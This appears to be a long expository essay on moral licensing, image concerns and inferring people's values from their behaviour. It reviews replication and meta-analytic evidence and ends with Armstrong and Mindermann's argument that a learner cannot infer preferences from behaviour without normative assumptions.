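In the first licensing study, *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) asked 200 Princeton undergraduates whether a sales job in the cement industry better suited a man or a woman. The description mentioned technical knowledge, harsh bargaining and visits to foremen, so that a man would seem the natural choice. Students answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant much better suited to a man.

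Some participants had first judged five sexist statements, such as "Most women are not really smart". Others had judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 of the five statements, and the second group 2.49. Men who had rejected the blatant statements then favoured a man for the job more strongly, scoring 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder statements and 4.6 for men who had judged none. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups. The shift did not appear in another 39 men who only rated how ambiguous the statements were, so reading the statements was not enough to produce it.

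In a second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job, one of whom was clearly the best. This star applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a police force whose officers told racist jokes. Students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer for the second job than the other students did (4.8 against 4.4). Picking the best applicant is weak evidence of an open mind, because rejecting that person would have been self-defeating. Monin and Miller concede this and compare the effect to tokenism.

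*Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009) extended the idea to generosity. Participants wrote a short story about themselves using words for good traits, such as "generous", or bad ones, such as "greedy". They could then pledge money to charity, and those who had used the good words pledged one fifth as much as those who had used the bad ones. A second experiment traced the effect to a change in how people saw themselves. In a third, participants imagined running a factory whose owners had agreed to use costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and those who had used the good words cooperated less.

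The one-fifth figure combines two effects. People who have just described themselves as good may give less than usual, which is licensing, and people who have just described themselves as bad may give more than usual, which is moral cleansing. Only a comparison with a neutral group can separate them. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated that people who wrote about their good traits in the first experiment gave less than the neutral group by d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, so the true value could lie anywhere between −0.11 and 1.35. That range includes zero, so this result alone does not establish that licensing exists.

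In other experiments, one good deed leads to another, a pattern called moral consistency. In 1979, Foss and Dempsey found that people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The usual explanation is that people infer their character from their actions and then act in keeping with it. People in Prelec and Bodner's self-signalling model also learn about themselves from their actions, so it isn't obvious in advance whether a good deed should make people feel free to lapse or commit them to behaving well.

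### Credits and credentials

Researchers explain licensing through moral credits or moral credentials. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* compares moral credits to a bank account, where a good deed is a deposit and a later lapse is a withdrawal. Marta would still think that taking the $8 was selfish, but she would feel that giving to the food bank entitled her to do it. A moral credential changes how she interprets the later act. Having given to the food bank, she is sure she is generous, so she decides that she must have taken the $8 because of her rent and not out of selfishness.

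Monin and Miller favoured the credentials explanation. They argued that a good record makes people less afraid that preferring a man for the job is sexist, without giving them any new reason for the preference. In Ridout's terms, the record adds a justification, much as the second film did in the cinema experiment, which Monin and Miller also cite. But they did not ask their students to explain how they interpreted their second choice. Ethan Meyers, a reviewer of a planned replication, objected that the original experiment therefore never tested the credentials explanation, as Chambers (2023) records in *Revisiting moral licensing*.

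Bayes' rule shows when a good record should protect someone's image. Suppose an observer gives even odds that Marta is generous, and that selfish people are twice as likely as generous ones to take the $8. Seeing her take it lowers the probability that she is generous from 0.50 to 0.33, a loss of 17 points. If she had first done something that generous people are eight times as likely to do, the probability would fall from 0.89 to 0.80, so the same lapse would damage her image about half as much. A good deed that generous people are only twice as likely to do would give no protection, since the probability would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, again a loss of 17 points. Choosing the best applicant for a job is similarly weak evidence. If a credential is what changed the students' answers in the second experiment, they must have overrated what that choice showed about them.

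If Marta's good deed earned her a credit, the lapse uses it up, so a learner should expect her next choice to be as generous as usual. If the deed gave her a credential instead, it need not run out, because she doesn't count the lapse as a lapse.

### The moral-balance model

The credits explanation translates easily into a planner:

P(good act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − λB)))

Here m is the net moral motive, which is how much better the good act is than the selfish one by the person's own values, minus what they give up by doing it. B is the moral balance, which is 0 after a neutral history, 1 after a good deed and −1 after a lapse. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the balance affects the next choice. A positive λ produces both licensing and cleansing, a negative λ produces consistency, and at λ = 0 the formula reduces to noisy rationality.

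In the opening example, Marta's moral weight of 0.8 makes splitting the money worth 1 more to her than keeping it, so at β = 1 her net motive is 1.

| λ | Chance of a good act after a lapse | After a neutral history | After a good deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (licensing and cleansing) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0 (no memory) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −1 (consistency) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Suppose that λ is 1 and that a learner without memory sees only what Marta does after good deeds. She splits half the time, so the learner infers a net motive of zero, meaning that her concern for the stranger exactly offsets the $3 she gives up. It would still infer that she cares about strangers, but with a moral weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

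Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem. If only her latest act counts towards the balance, she will do the good thing about 64 percent of the time in the long run, and a learner without memory will estimate her motive at 0.57. If every act counts forever, her balance rises until good deeds and lapses are equally likely and then stays around that level, so in the long run she does the good thing half the time whatever her motive is. A saint and a moderately decent person would have the same record, except that the saint's would start with a longer run of good deeds. Real people differ more than that, so if they do keep moral accounts, acts must count for less as they get older.

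A learner with memory can recover both numbers by comparing the two states, as it compared the two roles in the motorcycle case. The average of the log odds after a good deed and after a lapse is m, and half the difference is λ. But the learner has to compare the same person in both states, or assign the first act at random as an experimenter would, because people who have just done something good are, on average, more likely to do good anyway. Suppose that half the population has a motive of 2, the other half has a motive of 0, and nobody's past affects their next choice. A learner that pooled them all would see good acts follow good acts 74 percent of the time and follow lapses only 57 percent of the time. It would infer a λ of about −0.4, a consistency effect that no one in the population has.

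### Attempts to repeat the experiments

For several years, the evidence for a positive λ looked strong. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. With an effect that large, about 62 percent of people with a neutral history would behave better than the average person who has just done something good.

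By then, the 2014 replications had already cast doubt on Sachdeva's results. Two experiments with 105 and 150 Dutch students and a third with 940 Americans online found no licensing, either in donations or in the use of the imaginary factory's filters. Pooling them with the original experiments gave an estimated effect of 0.07, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. In the online experiment, people who had written about bad traits donated more than the neutral group, as cleansing predicts, but did not run the filters for longer. Around half the participants in each replication had ignored the instruction to write about themselves or had negated the words they were given. That could have hidden an effect, but excluding them did not reveal any licensing.

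Replications of Monin and Miller's experiments have had mixed results. A project that ran the same study in many laboratories, with 3,134 participants, found licensing, but the effect was d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the star-applicant experiment online with 932 Americans. In the police scenario the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom they excluded. In the cement scenario it was between −0.50 and −0.38, so people who had been able to choose a woman for the first job leaned less towards a man for the second. The credentials explanation predicts that a credential works better when both choices concern the same kind of prejudice, but Xiao, Li and colleagues did not find this.

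In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature, to avoid the objection that they had picked weak ones, and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Of 25 findings, 2 showed licensing, one of them only marginally, while 5 showed consistency and 18 showed no effect. In the original studies, 73 percent of findings had shown licensing. Most of those studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Even if the effects were as large as reported, a typical study would have had only a 59 percent chance of finding one.

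### How publication bias inflates an average

An average of 91 studies can still be wrong if the studies that found no effect are missing. Suppose that good deeds have no effect on later behaviour, and that a thousand research teams each test 80 people, about the average sample size in Blanken's review. By chance, about 25 teams will find a statistically significant licensing effect, which at this sample size requires a d of at least 0.44, and their estimates will average about 0.52. If journals publish those 25 studies and only 20 of the other 975, the published estimates will average about 0.28, nearly as large as Blanken's average, although the true effect is zero.

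When journals select for significance, published effects are larger in small studies than in large ones, because a large study can reach significance with a small effect. With 800 people per study, the results that reached significance by chance would average only about 0.17.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, found signs of publication bias in a later collection of licensing studies. After they corrected coding errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that had been entered as more than 3, the remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27. They then adjusted this average in two ways. The first method fits a line through the effects according to each study's precision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05 (range −0.26 to 0.16). The second estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to appear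 in the collection and compensates for the missing ones. It gave 0.18 (range 0.06 to 0.29).

The two ranges overlap between 0.06 and 0.16, which includes the many laboratories' result of 0.15. The higher estimate may still be too high. It is based on the assumption that selection favours only statistically significant results, but licensing researchers have often treated results that narrowly missed significance as support. When Kuper and Bott allowed for this in an exploratory analysis, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or lower.

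### Good acts and harmful acts

Blanken's review also left out most of the evidence for consistency, because it included only studies in which researchers had predicted licensing. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included both kinds of study and combined 217 effects from studies in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was harmful, such as cheating (0.25). Consistency appeared reliably only in experiments like the blood drive, where people agreed to a small request for help and then received a larger one (0.44). In a separate analysis of 132 effects, people who had first done something bad were reliably more likely to do good afterwards (0.27), but not reliably more or less likely to do further harm.

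This is hard to reconcile with the credentials explanation. People find it easier to reinterpret an ambiguous act than a plainly wrong one, and Ferguson and colleagues point out that failing to help usually seems more ambiguous than doing harm. Credentials should therefore license people to withhold help, but licensing appeared where the second act was harmful. The credits explanation fits the results little better, because it predicts licensing for both kinds of act, except where the harm would make the person look like a hypocrite. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains their results.

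The random replications by Donnelly and colleagues fit the same pattern, though with very few cases. The two licensing results were about under-reported income and immoral acts, and the five consistency results were about charity and the environment. A learner that used one λ for everything Marta does would probably get its sign wrong for some of her actions.

Similar writing tasks have produced different results. Sachdeva found licensing after people wrote about their good traits, Aquino and colleagues found consistency with the same kind of task in 2009, and the 2014 replications found neither. One proposal is that recalling a particular deed licenses people to lapse, while thinking about their character commits them to acting well. That would explain Aquino's result but not Sachdeva's.

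### Whether someone is watching

Licensing could work through reputation or through self-image. Monin and Miller tried to separate the two in their third experiment. In one group, the same experimenter handled both hiring decisions. In another, a second experimenter brought the police scenario, so the students believed that whoever read their second answer would not know about the first. The preference for a white officer was 4.9 with one experimenter and 4.8 with two, compared with 4.2 among students who had no credential. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But the experiment had only 30 participants across the three groups, too few to rule out a substantial difference between having one experimenter and having two.

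*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and coded how closely other people had observed each choice. Before correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.65 when participants answered to an experimenter or knew that others would see their responses, and 0.13 when nobody observed them. After correction, these figures became 0.51 and −0.01. The data from the observed studies were about nine times as likely if there was a real effect as if there was none, and for the unobserved studies the ratio was about the same in favor of no effect.

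This would explain many of the failed replications, since researchers ran most of them online, where participants have little reputation to protect. It also fits the Bayesian account of a good record, in which an observer who already thinks well of Marta holds a single lapse against her less. Rotella and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one.

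The evidence for the public effect is more limited than the size of the collection suggests, because it comes from only 11 effects and 546 people. That is about 50 people per effect, similar to the studies that produced Sachdeva's results. The plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and when the researchers varied their statistical assumptions, the estimate fell to between 0.22 and 0.47. The studies may also differ in other ways, because nobody randomly assigned them to be public or private. Experiments that varied the audience have produced conflicting results. Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing when both acts were public and consistency when the first was private, whereas Greene and Low found licensing only when people imagined that nobody would see the second act.

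### What value of λ a learner could defend

The moral-balance model uses log odds, so multiplying d by about 1.8 gives a rough estimate of λ for one good deed compared with a neutral history.

| Evidence | Effect | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Kuper and Bott, higher corrected estimate | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Kuper and Bott, lower corrected estimate | −0.05 | −0.1 |
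| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, repeated requests for help | −0.44 | −0.8 |

For private choices, the best starting value for λ is zero, and a learner should move more than about 0.3 from that only with good evidence about a particular person. A learner that assumed the λ of 1 from the earlier example would badly misjudge Marta's values if her past has no effect on her. In that case she splits 73 percent of the time after a good deed. The learner would infer that she had overcome a temptation to relax, raise its estimate of her net motive from 1 to 2, and conclude that she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own.

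For public choices in front of the same people, a value of around 0.5 is defensible, with uncertainty wide enough to cover 0 to 1.4. This is lower than the direct conversion of 0.9 because there are few observed studies and other assumptions give lower estimates. At 0.5, Marta would split 62 percent of the time after one good deed, and a learner that ignored her history would estimate her moral weight at 0.7 instead of 0.8. This error is modest compared with the effect of a hidden payoff, which could make the same weight look like 0.4. When someone who has already agreed to a small request for help receives a larger one, the learner should start with a negative value.

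These numbers are averages across people, and none of the experiments followed someone through a long series of deeds and lapses, so they do not show how quickly a moral balance fades. If Marta knows that the learner records what she does, she may also treat it as an audience, even when she is otherwise alone. Removing the effect of her history assumes that she shows her values best when she has done nothing notable beforehand, and her choices alone cannot establish that.

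## Whether private choices show values more truly than public ones

A learner that trusts only what people do in private could still misread their values. Licensing seems to depend on whether anyone is watching, so if Marta shares money mainly to impress others, her anonymous choices should be better evidence of what she values. But she may also want to look good to herself, and privacy wouldn't remove that motive. A learner that took her private choices at face value would then mistake some of that motive for concern about strangers.

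### The mirror experiments

Batson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people who cheat on a coin flip might deceive themselves. They might misperceive what they did, or they might avoid comparing it with their moral standards. Labels on the coin ruled out misperception. A mirror makes the comparison harder to avoid because seeing oneself draws attention to one's standards. Among participants who flipped the coin in front of a mirror, half took the better task, as expected from honest flips.

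The procedure was otherwise the same. If the mirror changed what people did, then without it they had been keeping their own standards out of mind, and their private choices were a poor guide to what they believed. But in the paper's third study, when nothing had brought moral standards to mind beforehand, self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. Self-awareness seems to make people bring their conduct and standards into agreement, and they can do this by changing either one.

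The mirror result also rests on only ten participants who flipped the coin in front of the mirror, as Defever points out. If 85 percent of flippers normally take the better task, which is at the low end of Batson's results, five or fewer out of ten would do so about 1 percent of the time. If 70 percent normally do, as Defever found, this would happen about 15 percent of the time.

Defever repeated the procedure with Batson's materials, including a sign on the mirror that said it belonged to another study. Another group sat surrounded by twelve more mirrors. Among those who flipped the coin, 68 percent took the better task with no mirror, 73 percent with one and 70 percent with all of them. Combining the single-mirror groups from both experiments gives 29 of 43, or 67 percent, so a mirror probably makes little difference to how many people cheat. Even a reliable effect would be ambiguous because,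 as Defever suggested, people might react to a mirror as they would to another person's eyes, in which case it would imitate an audience.

In *Facing yourself*, Falk (2021) had participants decide whether to give another person a painful electric shock for money. While deciding, some saw a live video of their own face, and others saw themselves in a mirror, watched a neutral video or had no video. *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel's (2025) review of the economic research, reports that people who saw themselves were significantly less likely to choose the shock. In experiments on lying, however, self-awareness made no difference, while an observer made people more honest. These studies give only weak support to the idea that people in private lose sight of their standards.

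### Whether people know that they are cheating

Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) asked whether hypocrites deceive themselves at all, in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* The published paper reports three studies with 256 participants, and a 2013 conference version includes a fourth, for a total of 320. The researchers used Batson's coin flip in a dictator game. Of 64 dictators, 26 chose to flip the coin, and all 26 got the division that favoured them. Honest flips would produce that result about once in 67 million attempts.

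People were willing to let the coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who was deceiving themselves about the cheating would have no reason to insist on this, so Lönnqvist and colleagues concluded that people flip the coin as conscious impression management. Hypocrisy was also more common among people who valued conformity, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to appear moral to others. In the fourth study, hypocrisy fell when people became more aware of how common it was in that situation. This may be because flipping a coin doesn't impress people who know that most flippers cheat.

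The fudging result conflicts with Batson's follow-up, in which most people who used the coin let the experimenter flip it. Higher stakes may explain the difference, since only a minority did so when the dull task could bring electric shocks.

People who know they are cheating may still want good news about themselves, as Prelec and Bodner's self-signaller does. But if Marta remembers losing the coin flip and taking the money anyway, having flipped the coin should not improve her self-image. It could still impress an experimenter who knows only that she flipped it. Conscious cheating of this kind is therefore better evidence that people want to look good to others than that they want to look good to themselves, unless they remember the flip and forget the result. A choice made behind a closed door may therefore not be private, because the person making it can still have the experimenter in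 mind.

### One price or a list of prices

The way a learner asks about values also affects how much concern about image distorts the answer. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares two common methods. In a direct choice, a person either gives up a fixed sum so that a donation goes ahead or keeps the money. With a price list, the person makes that choice for many sums, and a computer then draws one of the choices and carries it out. If people had no image concerns, both methods would reveal how much they valued the donation.

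The model uses the image utility function. Suppose half of people are generous and value a donation at €115, while the other half are selfish and value it at €20. The list runs from €0 to €200, and every sum is equally likely. Image concerns are low, so being seen as generous rather than selfish is worth €20.

In a direct choice at €25, everybody gives. A selfish person loses €5 by giving, but keeping the money when everyone else gives would cost €10 in image. The price list makes it harder to pass as generous. Since generous people are willing to give up as much as €115, a selfish person who stopped at €25 would still look selfish. The average loss from overstating the highest sum one would give up is

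loss = chance that the drawn sum lies between the true and stated values × (average of those sums − true value)

For a selfish person who claims to be willing to give up €115, this is 0.475 × €47.50, or about €23. That is more than the €20 a generous image is worth, so selfish people answer honestly and keep the money at €25. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect.

The list also makes generous people give less. In a direct choice at €120, they give because they gain €10 in image and lose only €5. On the list, their honest limit of €115 already sets them apart from selfish people, so they have no reason to go higher.

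Now suppose that a generous image is worth €180. A selfish person who chooses the donation at every price on the list loses €81 on average but gains €90 in image, even if everyone else does the same, so everybody chooses the donation at every price. In a direct choice at €120, giving costs a selfish person €100. If everyone gave, the image would be worth only €90, so some selfish people keep the money.

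| Value of a generous image | Sum to give up | Share who give in a direct choice | Share who give on the price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €25 | 100% | 50% |
| €20 | €120 | 50% | 0% |
| €180 | €120 | 90% | 100% |

When people care a lot about their image, the list makes it cheaper to look good, because a person who claims to be willing to give up €200 pays only the sum that the computer draws. People who state a limit below the top of the list also pay nothing if the drawn sum is higher than their limit. As a result, people who choose the donation at every price can seem to hold an absolute principle, although everyone in the model weighs gains against losses.

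In the 2023 version of the paper, Bénabou and colleagues show that the prediction for low image concerns becomes ambiguous when generosity varies continuously across people. The price list still produces more giving when image concerns are high.

### The life-saving donation

Bénabou and colleagues tested the model with 697 participants at the University of Bonn. Participants could trigger a €350 donation that would treat five tuberculosis patients in India and save one life on average, or they could take money for themselves. The amount they could take was €100 in the direct choice, while the price list had 21 amounts from €0 to €200.

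In the low-visibility groups, one participant made no choices and handed out the payments in envelopes without knowing what the others had chosen, so not even the experimenter could connect a choice with a person. In the high-visibility groups, participants knew in advance that they would have to read their choice aloud to a three-person committee that would rate how prosocial it was.

| Share who chose the donation over €100 | Direct choice | Price list |
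|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| High visibility | 62.5% | 71.9% |

Visibility raised giving by about 4 percentage points in the direct choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and by about 24 points on the price list. Visibility also reversed which method produced more giving, as the model predicts. Neither gap between the methods is quite significant by itself (p = 0.065 and 0.070), but the difference between the two effects of visibility is significant at the 1 percent level.

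A price list might also change answers for reasons unrelated to image, such as confusion. The researchers therefore ran a control experiment in which 366 people chose between money and a voucher for the university shop. At the price used in both methods, 25 percent chose the voucher when asked directly and 30 percent chose it on the list, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Someone who gives up €100 for a €350 donation appears to have a moral weight of at least 0.29. A learner would infer such a weight for 48 to 72 percent of participants, depending on how it asked and how visible their choices were. On the price list, the share who chose the donation even over €200 rose from 26 percent at low visibility to 44 percent at high visibility. A learner that saw only the public answers would therefore overestimate how many people value a life above any sum on offer.

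In the model, image concerns never reduce giving, so the lowest figure, 48 percent, is the closest to the truth. It is probably still too high, because participants in the low-visibility groups knew that an anonymous partner would see their choice. The researchers also carried out the choices of only one pair per session, about one participant in ten. In the model, this has the same effect as making image ten times as important, because people gain the image benefit whether or not they have to pay.

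### How researchers isolate self-image

When nobody else can learn what a person chose, any remaining motive to give may be self-image or a moral value. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Bursztyn and colleagues that offered Pakistani men a bonus for thanking the US government. Many refused even when the choice was private. Refusals were less common when the choice was public, so doubts about anonymity don't explain the private refusals. Bénabou and Henkel attribute them to self-image. But a man might refuse to thank the US government because he objects to its policies, and a learner that discounted his refusal as self-image would miss a real conviction.

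Private honesty is also hard to interpret. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die where nobody could see it and paid them according to the number they reported. They estimated that as many as 39 percent reported honestly and that 22 percent lied to get the maximum payment. People may tell the truth because they object to lying or because they want to think of themselves as honest.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing what an act implies about someone's character. Before a ballot on banning the dehorning of cattle, Mechtenberg and colleagues told half of their participants that people who harm animals also tend to harm humans, and the other half that empathy with animals and empathy with humans are unrelated. The information changed how people intended to vote and how they later said they had voted, as self-signalling predicts. Both groups had the same facts about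 cattle, so the effect probably came from concern about image, unless some voters thought a ban would also protect people.

Confusion can produce the same behavior as a wish to protect one's self-image, as it did in the experiments with hidden payoffs. Researchers therefore look for mistakes that fall mostly in one direction, since a confused person should remember good and bad news about themselves equally poorly. They also use control tasks that have no bearing on character, as Exley and Kessler did.

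Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants and try to provide it, in which case the experiment measures social image. Double-blind payment reduces this risk. Some researchers contact participants again later with a survey that seems unrelated, and others tell one group what they expect. In a study of products popular with right-wing extremists, Schneider told participants that the researchers expected them to offer less than usual, and this did not change their offers.

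In a survey about income, Bottan and colleagues estimated that people value self-image at no more than 19 percent of what they value social image. If the same were true of morality, privacy would remove most of the distortion. However, the choices were hypothetical and concerned status, and Bénabou and Henkel think the design may understate the value of self-image and overstate that of social image.

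Almost all experiments on self-image compare different groups of people. They can show that self-image affects behaviour on average, but a learner also needs an estimate of how much it affects the particular person whose values are being inferred.

### What a learner would need to observe

With the question format held constant, the highest sum that Marta would give up for a donation is roughly

V + s + a

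where V is what the donation is worth to her, s is what self-image adds and a is what the audience adds. If she would give up €70 in private and €95 in front of others, then a is €25. The private answer shows only that V and s add up to €70. To separate them, the learner has to change what the choice says about her without changing the donation, as Mechtenberg and colleagues did with their voters. Letting people look up the consequences after they have decided serves a similar purpose, because ignorance no longer protects their image.

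The learner must also avoid changing the question format and the visibility at the same time. In Bonn, comparing private direct choices with public price lists would have suggested that visibility adds 13 points, when the effect was 4 points in one format and 24 in the other. The learner should instead ask Marta in both formats at several levels of visibility. If the formats agree at every level, concern for her image probably has little influence on her answers. Agreement at only one level is weaker evidence, because formats that respond differently to visibility still agree at the level where their ranking reverses.

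Answers are especially open to distortion when people can sound generous without giving anything up. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that people offered significantly more to protect endangered animals when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real. The difference was not significant for a restaurant voucher.

Asking the same person repeatedly can also bias the answers. In laboratory experiments in China, Hong and colleagues found that people gave more in public as the audience grew, then gave less in private. If the learner always asked Marta in public first, her private answers might understate how much she cares. The learner should vary the order and leave time between the questions.

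A learner can't fully copy the double-blind procedure from Bonn either, because it has to identify which choices are Marta's. It could use anonymous groups to estimate how much visibility and question format change people's answers, then correct Marta's answers by the average change. That would work only if she cares roughly as much about her image as other people do.

Bénabou and colleagues argue that predictions of what people will do should include their concern for their image, but that counting this concern when valuing a public good can greatly overstate its social value. In their model, one person's gain in reputation is another's loss, so the two cancel out across the population. A system that predicts how much a town will donate should therefore include image concerns, but one that decides how to spend the town's budget has reason to leave them out.

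## What must be assumed before conduct can reveal values

Bénabou and colleagues may be right to leave reputation out of the social value of a donation, but their participants' choices in Bonn could not have shown this. Marta's choices also can't show which parts of the error models are values. In the hidden-information game, when she sees that her interests and the stranger's conflict, the image model assigns 6.30 to sharing and 6.20 to taking the $6, so at β = 1 she shares 52 percent of the time. Those totals combine her own payoff, her concern for the stranger and her image. A learner could count all three as values, or treat some of them as biases that the planner adds before she chooses.

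| Counted as her values | Counted as bias | Predicted chance of sharing | What a system serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, stranger's payoff, image | Nothing | 52% | Share |
| Own payoff, stranger's payoff | Image | 52% | Take the $6 |
| Stranger's payoff | Own payoff, image | 52% | Share |

In the last row, self-interest is a temptation that distracts Marta from what she cares about. More data can't favour one row over another, because all three give the same predictions in every situation.

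### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They write

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer, or in new places, would add nothing.

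Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but if the person always acts optimally, an observer can tell the functions apart by watching the person in enough other environments. Watching more environments is not enough when the observer doesn't know how the person departs from optimal behaviour.

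The potential loss is large, according to a result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which it suffers at least half the maximum possible loss. Suppose the system must keep or give away $10 for someone who may value keeping it at 1 and giving it away at −1, or the reverse. The system could lose the full 2 points with either choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, which is the lowest the system can guarantee.

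### Three explanations of a selfish dictator

Suppose Leo keeps all the money in every dictator game he plays. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planners that would each explain his behaviour perfectly when paired with a suitable reward function.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and keeps the money mechanically |
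| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to keep the money and does so rationally |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He would rather share and gets it wrong every time |

A system that accepted the greedy explanation would keep money for Leo, and one that accepted the anti-greedy explanation would give it away.

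The greedy explanation's reward function rewards Leo for his acts themselves, not for money, even though the explanation sounds like common sense in his case. For Marta, the same explanation would assign one reward for splitting when the screen shows the stranger's payoff and another for not pressing the button when the payoff is hidden. She would never make a mistake, because wanting something would just mean doing it, so the reward function could not help her with any decision she would otherwise get wrong.

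### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Leo would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that together explain his behaviour must take nearly that many bits, since a few more instructions would turn them into a program that reproduces it. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only the million-bit program plus a short addition, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does", so all three are close to the shortest explanation possible.

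A reasonable explanation also has to specify which of Leo's acts are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an explanation of anchoring would have to include how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for each product, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but don't prove, that such details make the reasonable explanation longer than the absurd ones. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, a thousand extra bits would make the reasonable explanation vastly less probable than the absurd ones.

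Simplicity may not be enough to identify Leo's real values. The shortest description of his behaviour might be one that describes his real values and biases, but reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more instructions. If those instructions take 10 bits, simplicity would favour the reasonable explanation over its opposite by about 1,000 to 1. However, this ratio has no meaning on its own because it depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". Choosing a language for that reason would already assume that the reasonable explanation is the right one.

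Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three in the table, but not mixtures of them.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating the odds or reading Bob's behaviour. Even then, an observer would have to know what each variable stood for, which is much harder to work out in a brain.

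### What a normative assumption is

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Almost everyone, for example, regards anchoring as a bias rather than an expression of a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, that were not learned from observing behaviour alone. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two explanations of the same policy. Because no observation could confirm such an assumption, he treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way to discover that function.

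*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) instead treats values as psychological facts. On that view, an assumption about Leo could be false even if none of his choices would ever show it. If Armstrong is right, designers need to decide which definition they can defend, but if de Font-Reaulx is right, they should also look for evidence from psychology and from what people say.

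Armstrong's example of a normative assumption is that expressions of regret reveal what people want. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. A learner that makes this assumption can infer that the person prefers the sword. Otherwise, the person might simply like saying "happy" after receiving a sword. Even under the assumption, the person could be a perverse planner who wanted to lie about the gift and bungled the lie. Seeing them try to get the sword would make that less plausible.

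Whether people express regret also depends on the setting, since they rarely complain about a present in front of the relative who gave it. A learner would need to know when to believe them. That may not require a long list of rules. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple assumption can single out a complicated reward function.

### A gift in January and a refusal in February

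Suppose Marta gives $50 to a famine appeal in January, when a neighbour collects at her door. In February the same appeal arrives by post, and she throws it away. That evening she says she ought to have given. A researcher asks her to propose a rule for donors as if she did not know whether she would be a donor or someone who needs the food, and she says donors should give every month. After a week of thinking about her budget and what she owes other people, she concludes that one gift each winter is enough.

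A system that manages her donations could take any of these as her value.

| What counts as her value | Verdict on February | March appeal | Next January's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her unobserved choice | She did what she wanted, and January was for show | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her own moral judgement that evening | A lapse | Give | Give |
| Her judgement without knowing her role | A lapse | Give | Give |
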